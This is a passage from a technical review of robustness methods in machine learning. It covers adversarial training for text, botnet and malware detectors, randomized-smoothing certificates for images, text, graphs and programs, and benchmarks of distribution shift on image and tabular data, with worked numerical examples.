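The unrealistic text examples contained altered characters, such as "pKorly" for "poorly". A spelling checker filtered out 87% of the successful ones and 7% of those from TextFooler, the synonym attack used for the realistic training. Training on misspellings produced 36% to 56% of the improvement from realistic training.

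Neither model trained on PWWS, so the comparison is fair in that respect. When the test used TextFooler itself, training on misspellings produced only 12% to 31% of the improvement. How realistic misspellings are also depends on the application, since people who post abuse may misspell words on purpose.

In botnet detection, adversarial training with PGD examples worked as well as training with realistic ones, even though none of the PGD examples could occur in real network traffic. The realistic examples take more compute to generate and came from FENCE, an attack that changes one column at a time and updates the columns related to it. Both attacks pushed records in similar directions and made their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model trained to resist PGD also resisted FENCE.

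The 100% figures need some caution. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 0.635, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, so its robustness has limited practical value. In addition, FENCE relies on gradients, and the genetic search had defeated botnet models that withstood gradient attacks.

In malware detection, training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate hardly helped. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows programs and runs them in isolation to check that they still work. Training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and training on MOEVA examples slightly lowered it. The MOEVA examples obeyed every rule the researchers had written down for the tabular data, but this was not enough to imitate changes to real programs.

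The likely reason is that AIMED made different and much larger changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a program's features by the distance to the nearest harmless program that the model classified correctly. The average ratio was 42 for AIMED and at most 0.02 for the attacks that took little computation. The directions of the changes also matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), compared with at least 0.88 in the botnet data.

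The three tasks also used different models and training methods. The botnet models were neural networks trained on new attacks throughout, whereas the malware model was a random forest retrained once. But the same retraining with AIMED's examples raised robust accuracy to 95.2%, so the retraining method can't be why the examples that take less compute to generate failed.

Increasing the number of easily generated examples did not help either. Robustness stayed about the same when the team increased the malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and longer training on misspellings never produced as much robustness as training on synonyms. This evidence suggests that a developer start with a small batch of easily generated examples and measure robust accuracy under a realistic attack. If it doesn't rise, the remaining effort would be better spent on realistic examples.

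### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared defences on a larger scale in *TabularBench*. They evaluated more than 200 models, built from five kinds of neural network, with and without adversarial training and artificial training data. They required public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relations between columns, and found only five.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Rules relating columns |
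|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Credit (LCLD) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive-care survival (WiDS) | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different counts for some datasets. For the credit dataset, it lists 10 rules and 47 columns. The extra columns probably come from splitting categories into yes/no columns. Anyone comparing a new result with the benchmark should use the rules in the benchmark's software.

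The next table shows robust accuracy under CAA before and after adversarial training, without artificial data.

| Network | Botnet traffic (%) | Credit (%) | Malware (%) | Phishing addresses (%) | Intensive care (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 94 → 95 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94 → 96 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
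| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 95 → 92 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93 → 93 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 50.3 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 97 → 99 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

In Simonetto and colleagues' figures, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of 25 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although they write that it improved in all cases. The gains are large for credit and phishing. The earlier paper on CAA reports almost the same figures for four of the datasets and says the models were trained on ordinary PGD examples. This adds to the evidence that training a model on rows that could not occur in real data can help protect it against adversarial rows that could.

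Some of the falls in accuracy come from failed training, not from a stronger attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on credit fell from 67.4% to 0.0% even without an attack, and STG's fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. These figures cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise, which for credit means the bad risks.

A model that labelled every web address as phishing would be useless, yet it would be 100% accurate on phishing addresses, with or without an attack. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of harmless addresses it wrongly flags. The benchmark's appendix also reports precision, which a developer should check before choosing a model.

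The high scores on malware may mostly reflect the small perturbation budget, an L2 distance of 0.5. Many columns in that dataset record whether a program uses a particular function. If the software stores these values as 0 and 1, changing one of them moves the example a distance of 1, twice the budget. AIMED, which edits real programs, changed 266 columns in every example, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would perform against such attacks.

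Attacks that ignore a domain's rules can make a model look safer than it is, as Silva and colleagues found with AURORA. In TabularBench, such an attack often stops at an impossible row and may miss a possible row nearby that would fool the model. The benchmark counts the impossible row as correctly classified. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that follow them.

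Cutmix, one successful defence, came from image research, where it pastes part of one photograph into another to create extra training images. Simonetto and colleagues adapted it to tables by joining half of the columns from one row with the other half from another row of the same class. Used with adversarial training, it gave the best robust accuracy in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and network, and often beat more complex ways of generating artificial data. No method was best in every combination, so a developer has to compare several on their own data.

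The benchmark covers only neural networks. Lenders that use decision trees can run the genetic search on their models, because it needs no gradients, but they can't assume the defences will work equally well.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Text offers another way to reuse image methods, because a developer can make small changes to word embeddings during training. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with a single gradient step:

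$$r = -\epsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

Here $s$ contains the embeddings of all the words in a text, $p(y \mid s)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and $r$ is the perturbation that lowers this probability fastest. The developer trains the model on $s + r$ with the original label. The method first puts all embeddings on a common scale, because the model could otherwise make the perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

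A variant called virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate on unaltered film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. It trains the model to give similar probabilities before and after the perturbation, which requires no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The extra data may account for part of the gain. Random noise of a similar size helped less, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

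In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to larger language models. They took several PGD steps on the embeddings, accumulated the model's gradients across the steps, and updated the model once at the end. The average score on the GLUE language tests rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. For image models, by contrast, they cite losses in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

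The difference may come more from the purpose of the training than from the data. Miyato and colleagues chose the perturbation size that worked best on unaltered validation text, whereas image researchers usually set it to match the attack they want to resist, even if ordinary accuracy suffers. When Dyrmishi and colleagues trained text models on altered words instead of altered embeddings, accuracy on unaltered tweets fell by up to 3.9 points, but accuracy on news barely changed.

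Better accuracy on ordinary text also doesn't show that a model resists attacks. Miyato and colleagues state that their method is not meant as a defence, partly because an attacker presumably cannot access the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who can change embeddings as strictly stronger than one who edits text, but this holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to include the embeddings of the replacement words.

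Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2) and "great" has (0.6, 0.6). The distance between them is 0.5. Training with a budget of 0.1 makes the model stable close to "good" but does not expose it to "great". A larger budget would include the synonym, but might also include words with a different meaning.

Developers can use the same approach, called continuous adversarial training, to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. They perturb the embeddings of a request to make a harmful reply more likely, then train the chatbot to make a refusal more likely. This avoids a slow search through possible wordings at every training step. To find out whether it protects a chatbot, developers have to test it with requests that people could type, including harmless ones that the chatbot should still answer.

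## Moving certified guarantees to another domain

A model that withstands every attack its developer tries may still fail against a better one, as some botnet detectors did when researchers let the attack's genetic search run longer. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated perturbation set alters the prediction, so it covers even attacks within that set that nobody has invented yet. Researchers developed randomized smoothing, a leading way to obtain such guarantees, mainly for images and have since built versions for text, graphs and malware.

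### Smoothing an image classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier into one that decides by vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise to each, meaning random amounts drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy and predict the class that wins the most votes.
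3. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's true vote share and an upper bound $p_B$ on the share of any other class.
4. Convert the two bounds into a safe radius.

The radius is:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

No change smaller than $R$ in L2 distance can alter the result of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

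The formula works because altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the classifier gives the same answers in the overlap. The proof assumes the worst possible classifier, one whose mistakes all lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, a shift of 0.64 lowers the winner's share only from 90% to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger set, so Gaussian noise leads naturally to an L2 ball.

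Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. On ImageNet, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

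Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds and 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The developer also has to train the original classifier on noisy images, since it would otherwise do badly on the copies.

### Gaussian noise on words and categories

If a table codes teachers as 1, nurses as 2 and drivers as 3, adding noise of 0.4 to a nurse's code gives 2.4, which matches no occupation. Rounding doesn't help much, because the noise would then turn nurses into teachers or drivers far more often than into an occupation coded as 40, and renumbering the list would change the guarantee. Programs have the same problem. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that adding −0.09 to a byte does not produce a byte, and that Lp distances cannot be used to compare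 files of different lengths.

Giving each occupation its own yes/no column removes the arbitrary order, but changing a column from 0 to 1 moves the input an L2 distance of 1. The radius of 0.64 is smaller than that, so the only changes it covers in such a column are to impossible values such as 0.3. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the winning class's vote share would have to exceed 97.7% for the guarantee to cover even one flipped column.

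### Synonym substitution for text

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replace Gaussian noise with random word substitutions. They first build a synonym table, counting two words as synonyms if their embeddings are similar enough. To make a noisy copy of a text, they replace each word at random with one of up to 100 words linked to it by chains of synonyms. The guarantee covers every version of the text that an attacker could make by replacing any number of words with synonyms from the table.

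The certificate depends on how much the possible replacements for a word overlap with those for its synonyms. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap for word $i$, the vote share of any class can change by at most:

$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The prediction is safe if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. For example, if three words have an overlap of 0.9 and all the others have an overlap of 1, then $q$ is 0.27 and the lead must exceed 54 percentage points.

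Even in a long review, many overlaps can be complete. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, all of them share the same list of replacements, and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. Longer lists therefore make the guarantee easier to obtain, but they also make the meaning of the text less clear. With at most 20 replacements per word, one model was 88.5% accurate on ordinary film reviews and had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With up to 1,000, its ordinary accuracy was 67.5% and its certified accuracy was 65.1%.

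The best model, based on BERT, reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on the film reviews. An ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under a synonym attack. Each certificate required 5,000 noisy copies. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible ratings, the certified accuracy was 24.92%, a weak result because a model that always predicted the most common rating would be perfectly robust and right at least 20% of the time.

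### Random flips for graphs and other discrete data

In a graph of research papers, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. Yes/no entries record which papers are linked and which words appear in each abstract, and most entries are "no". Flipping every entry with the same probability would therefore hide the real information among random additions. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) shows this for the links between 2,810 papers. Flipping only 1% of the possible links would add about 28 random links per paper, compared with an average of six real ones.

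Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete entries with a high probability, $p_-$, and add them with a low probability, $p_+$. The guarantee covers every graph an attacker can produce with at most $r_d$ deletions and $r_a$ additions.

To certify a prediction, they group the noisy copies by $q$, the number of altered entries that the noise flipped, and calculate how much likelier each group is under the original input than under the altered one:

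$$\eta_q = a^{\,q-r_d} \cdot b^{\,q-r_a}, \qquad \text{where } a = \frac{p_+}{1-p_-} \text{ and } b = \frac{p_-}{1-p_+}$$

Suppose $p_-$ = 0.6 and $p_+$ = 0.01, the correct class wins 90% of the votes, and an attacker deletes one word from an abstract. Copies that still contain the word ($q$ = 0) are 40 times as likely under the original abstract as under the altered one, while copies without it ($q$ = 1) are 0.606 times as likely. In the worst case, the classifier's correct answers fall where they help the altered abstract least, so it is right on every copy that contains the word and on only as many of the others as it needs to reach 90%.

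| Noisy copies | Share under the original | Share under the altered version | Correct votes, original | Correct votes, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 40% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Word absent | 60% | 99% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 90% | 83.5% |

The correct class keeps at least 83.5% of the votes, so the prediction does not change. The same calculation guarantees the prediction against up to three deletions but only one addition, because two additions could reduce the correct class's share to 33%.

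In the experiments, this noise gave an average guarantee of 10.0 deleted words or 3.4 added ones, compared with 2.0 of either when both probabilities were 0.1. These figures measure how stable the predictions are, not certified accuracy. On ImageNet images, the same method reached a certified accuracy of 54% for one changed value and 18% for seven.

The graph experiments used a million noisy copies, but the certificates took only about half a second per paper, probably because one noisy graph provides a vote for every paper in it.

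### Random deletion for malware

Huang and colleagues apply smoothing to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The noise deletes each byte with probability $p_{del}$. The guarantee covers every file within a stated edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace.

Deletion alone is enough noise to cover all three kinds of edit. If an attacker replaces $r$ bytes, the noise deletes all of those positions with probability $p_{del}^r$, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original file. The winner's vote share $\mu$ can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{del}^r$. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, which gives a simple formula for two classes with equal thresholds:

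$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

If the noise deletes 99.5% of the bytes and the classifier labels 98% of the copies malicious, the radius is log 0.52 / log 0.995, or 130 bytes after rounding down. Even if it labeled every copy malicious, the radius would be only 138 bytes.

At this noise level, certified accuracy on one dataset was 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes, and ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. It is surprising that a detector works at all with only one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that useful signals recur throughout a file and that this dataset may be easy. On another dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced ordinary accuracy to 86.9%, with a typical radius of 68 bytes.

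Each file needed 5,000 noisy copies. Certifying about 13,900 test files took up to 65 hours, compared with five minutes to classify them without smoothing.

### What moved and what researchers had to rebuild

The vote carried over to the new domain unchanged, along with the idea of measuring how much the noisy copies of two inputs overlap. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the general principle that a developer can choose any noise distribution if they can bound how differently a classifier can behave under two such distributions. The argument requires only the classifier's answers, so it also applies to decision trees.

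Each time, researchers had to replace the noise and the distance measure, then retrain the model on the new noise. For malware, they also had to replace part of the proof, because the argument that gives the largest possible radius for images was too difficult for edit distance. Huang and colleagues used a looser bound instead, so the true safe radius may be larger.

| Input | Noise | Guaranteed set | Result | Noisy copies per certificate | Chance of error |
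|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Gaussian | L2 distance below 0.5 | 49% certified accuracy | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | Random synonyms | Any number of listed synonyms | 87.35% certified accuracy | 5,000 | 1% |
| Words in a citation graph | Separate flips for "yes" and "no" | Limited additions and deletions | Average of 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Windows programs | Deletion of 99.5% of bytes | Up to 128 byte edits | 91% certified accuracy | 5,000 | 5% |

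The results cannot be used to rank the domains by robustness, because the malware detector has two classes and the photograph classifier has 1,000, and no common scale relates 128 bytes to an L2 distance of 0.5.

### Guaranteed sets and realistic changes

A certificate is useful only if its perturbation set contains the changes that could happen in use, and the sets above often leave them out, even for images. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture by one step out of 255 is invisible, but it has an L2 distance of 1.5, which is outside the sets for radii of 0.5 and 1.0. Adding a large sticker changes the picture by a much greater distance.

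The text guarantee covers only word substitutions listed in the synonym table, so it does not cover deliberate misspellings or added sentences. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words to future work.

For malware, 128 bytes is more than the typical change made by two published attacks that edit file headers. Other attacks change between tens of kilobytes and several megabytes. Stronger noise cannot extend the guarantee to changes that large. Even with a unanimous vote, guaranteeing 10,000 bytes would require deleting 99.993% of the file, leaving about 70 bytes per megabyte. Smoothing can still help against changes outside the guarantee. The smoothed detector resisted four of six published attacks better than the unprotected one, but this is a test result that a better attack could overturn.

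In graphs, the changes that are hardest to certify are often the easiest to make. A fraudster can usually create new links more easily than delete other people's, and a few new links can outweigh the six that a typical node has. Bojchevski and colleagues offer a good partial solution for links added before the model saw the graph. In that case, the clean graph is a few deletions away from the observed one, so a guarantee against deletions shows that the model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph. The guarantee does not help against links added later.

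A guaranteed set can also contain too many inputs. The malware set includes broken programs that no attacker would use. Including them keeps the guarantee valid but may make the radius smaller than necessary. Inputs with a different correct answer are a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues give the examples "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment model guaranteed against every one-word change must get one of the two sentences wrong. Restricting the changes to synonyms avoids this, as long as the synonym table is right.

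### Language models, mixed tables and programs since 2025

Recent work has improved the guarantees for text, but the number of queries required remains a serious obstacle for large models. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), a certificate takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. If a model needed one second per answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours on one machine. The paper studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. Its guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the accompanying text.

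*CluCERT* (2025) filters text before certification to reduce computation and strengthen certificates for language models, then calculates the radius on the filtered text. Attackers edit the original text, so a user also needs to know how those edits affect the filtered version.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved deletion noise for text. Existing methods deleted words at the same rate from every text, but long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classifiable, so AdaptDel makes the rate depend on length. Across four language tasks, the typical number of texts in the guaranteed set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is only about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by up to six million. The "likes" and "hates" problem also applies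 here, although it matters less for sorting news by topic than for judging opinions. The tests did not include programs, so the 2023 malware results remain the better evidence for malware detection.

Inputs that mix numbers and categories are also difficult to certify, because separate guarantees for each do not add up to a joint one. Suppose a credit model approves an applicant with 90% of the votes. Changing either the income or the employment status might reduce this to 60%, which is still an approval, but changing both could reduce it to 30% and reverse the decision. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by combining Gaussian noise on the numbers with discrete noise on the categories and calculating the worst case for both at once. The method was tested on a table with both kinds of column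 and on a safety filter for pictures with captions, where a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be harmful together.

This is the most promising certificate so far for tables, but other recent work still relies on continuous noise. *SPLITZ* (2024) compares smoothing methods on a census table that includes occupation and education, where the meaning of a distance depends on how the categories are coded. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies radii of at most 0.15 for network records that include yes/no flags. The paper calls this conservative because no attacker within that radius can flip a flag. But flipping a flag moves the record a distance of 1, so the guarantee does not cover a real attacker who can do so. The paper leaves a rigorous treatment of mixed columns to future work. It also reports that both decision-tree models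 and language models needed training on noisy records before their certificates were useful.

A lender could avoid part of the problem by certifying only the figures that applicants control. Suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of 500 euros to the amount requested, recalculates the ratio of loan to income for every copy, and leaves the verified columns unchanged. If 90% of the copies lead to approval, the formula from Cohen and colleagues guarantees that changing the amount by less than about 640 euros will not alter the decision. An applicant could submit any of the altered applications that this guarantee covers. If applicants can also misstate their employment status, the lender needs the joint calculation.

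## Moving methods for distribution shift to another domain

Adversarial training and certificates deal with changes to single inputs, so they can't protect a lender whose applicants start to default more often in a recession. Researchers have developed separate training methods for distribution shift and tested most of them first on images.

### Changes in the mix and changes in meaning

Suppose 80% of a lender's past applicants were employees, of whom 5% defaulted, and 20% were self-employed, of whom 10% defaulted. The lender approves anyone whose risk of default is below 15%, so it approves both groups. Later, self-employed people make up 60% of applicants but default as often as before. Only the mix of inputs has changed, which researchers call covariate shift. The lender can adapt its old data by giving each record $x$ a weight:

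$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ are the shares of such records among new and old applicants. Employees get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and self-employed people a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The lender can calculate these weights before any new loan has defaulted, because they depend only on the inputs. Reweighting helps most when a model is too simple to fit every group well, but it can't help with a group that is missing from the old data.

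Now suppose the chance of default for self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 25%. This is called concept shift, because the same inputs now go with a different chance of default. The lender should start refusing these applicants, but its old records don't show the change. Giving every self-employed record more weight doesn't help, because 10% of them are still defaults. The lender needs new outcomes, or a new column that explains the change, such as the applicant's trade if the recession has mainly hit builders.

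A third term, label shift, refers to a change in the share of each outcome. The lender's overall default rate rises from 6% to 8% if only the mix changes, and to 9% if only the risk of self-employed applicants changes, so a rise in the overall rate could come from either change.

Tables can also lose or gain columns, which *TabFSBench* (2025) calls feature shift. Its example is traffic-monitoring equipment that fails or is replaced.

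### Which kind is common in images and in tables

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the WhyShift benchmark and explains why image and tabular data should differ. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the picture contains nearly everything that determines the label. A table often leaves out causes of the outcome. For example, a disease may be more common in one region than another among patients with identical records, because their ways of life differ and no column records this.

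Liu and colleagues tested this on US census data and on traffic data by training models in one place or year and testing them in another. To find out how much of the lost accuracy came from changed meaning, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares old and new outcomes on a shared population, made up of inputs that are common in both datasets:

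$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)+p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

In the loan example, the shared population is 64% employees and 36% self-employed. Suppose both the mix and the risk have changed, and the model predicts repayment for everyone.

| Applicants | Outcomes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix | Old | 94.0 |
| Shared mix | Old | 93.2 |
| Shared mix | New | 87.8 |
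| New mix | New | 83.0 |

The middle step, a loss of 5.4 points, counts as changed meaning, and the other two, 5.6 points in total, as a changed mix. This split is partly a convention, since changing the mix alone would have lowered accuracy by only two points.

By this measure, changed meaning caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the cases in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. The paper reports 169 such cases, but that seems to be the total number of natural pairs of places or years in the study, including one that lost only 6.4 points. The true number may be much smaller, since no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, whereas 41 out of 47 does.

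The result fits the explanation about missing columns, but the datasets cover only a few subjects, such as income, health insurance and road accidents. Data type is also an imperfect guide. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS* that many shifts in medicine come from changes in clinical procedures or in the definition of the label. These changes can affect a model that reads X-rays as easily as one that reads laboratory values.

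### Three training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Every example counts equally, so a large group has more influence than a small one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

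$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.1 on 900 employees and 0.5 on 100 self-employed people, and another has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. The first model is better under ERM, because its overall average loss is 0.14 compared with 0.21. The second is better under Group DRO, because its worst group loss is 0.3 compared with 0.5. As long as the loss within each group stays the same, the second model's average loss can't exceed 0.3, whatever the proportions of the two groups. Group DRO therefore protects against a new mix of known groups, but not against a recession that changes the risk within them.

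Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for some changes in meaning. It splits the model into a part $\phi$ that turns the input into features and a simple classifier $w$ that makes the prediction from them. It then looks for features for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment $e$, such as each region or year:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R_e(v \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

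$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose people who apply by phone default more often than others in one region and less often in another, while heavy debts predict default equally well in both. IRM should produce a model that ignores the phone column and uses the debts. This is possible only because the training data contain both regions. If a recession changes the relationship between debts and default in a way that no earlier region or year did, IRM can't account for it.

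Developers usually replace the condition with a penalty added to the average loss. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that such penalties can raise the average loss so much that the model gets worse on both old and new data. The paper instead proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the average loss.

### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets with a shared testing tool, DomainBed. Each dataset contains pictures from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all sources but one and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

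With settings chosen using data from the training sources, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. The best of the other six methods reached 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because of a larger network, more varied training images and more careful tuning than in earlier studies.

Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes. On this dataset, IRM did no better than ERM (51.8% against 52.0%) when settings were chosen on the training sources. When settings were chosen on data from the test source, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM may therefore help when the relation changes, but in this test it needed labelled data from the new conditions, and a developer could also use that data for training.

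WILDS covers more kinds of data. Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications: six of images, two of text, one of molecules and one of program code. WILDS has no tabular or speech data. The next table gives results for five of the datasets. The measures differ between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | ERM without the shift | ERM with the shift | Group DRO with the shift | IRM with the shift |
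|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Molecules, new structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Online comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Program code, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |

Group DRO clearly helped only with recognising abusive online comments, where the group with the lowest accuracy is a small minority of the training data. Group DRO was designed for this kind of problem. IRM also improved results on the comments, but only because Koh and colleagues' implementation showed the model extra examples from the minority. The differences for tumour tissue are too small to matter, since results varied by six to eight points between repeated runs.

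WILDS is a weak test of shifts where the same input can have a different label, because its creators wanted shifts that a model could realistically learn to handle. They considered a genomics dataset in which the label for a DNA sequence can depend on the cell type, but left it out, partly because they could not train a single model that worked for all the cell types.

### TableShift and WhyShift

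*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports the first large comparison on tabular data, covering 19 methods and 15 binary classification tasks in areas such as health, education, public policy and lending. Each method got 100 tuning trials per task. The best-tuned boosted trees lost 1.25 percentage points when predicting incomes in a new region, 22.6 when predicting whether borrowers with a different estimated risk level would repay a credit line, and 34.5 when predicting pupils' answers at new schools. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so these figures don't show how often shifts harm tabular models.

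No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, three kinds of boosted decision trees with ordinary training. The methods designed for distribution shift often had a smaller performance gap between old and new data, but only because they did worse on the old data. This agrees with the results on images, with two reservations. Group DRO ran on a plain neural network, so its results against boosted trees partly reflect the difference in model type. Five of the tasks, including the lending one, have only one training group, so Gardner and colleagues could not use IRM on them.

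Accuracy fell more where the share of each outcome had changed more (a correlation of 0.71). Part of this loss may not reflect a failure of the model. In the loan example, approving everyone remains the best policy when only the mix changes, but its accuracy falls from 94% to 92%.

Gardner and colleagues also suggest, as an exploratory finding, that the remaining losses may come more from changed inputs than from changed meaning, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. They base this on a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the inputs and changes in the model's predictions. But a trained model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so they can't reflect a change in meaning, and the correlation does little to settle the disagreement.

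In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods with 200 combinations of settings each and found that the ranking of the methods changed from one shift to the next. Ensembles of decision trees were among the best on new data in six of seven selected cases. But their accuracy fell about as much as that of the other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the old data better.

Changing the data helped more than changing the training method. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars lost about ten percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues looked for the groups whose outcomes differed most between the two places and found many graduates in fields such as business and education. They suspected that language mattered and added a column for English proficiency, which cut the loss to about two points. The same column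 made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a column that helps in one place may not help in another.

Later work on tabular data found similar results. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the WhyShift study, so it is not independent confirmation. Its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of old and new data, and 45 methods. Changed meaning was still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the set of shifts a method was designed to withstand. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites evidence that combining several models, another general way to improve accuracy, helps tabular predictions under shift.

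### Whether accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

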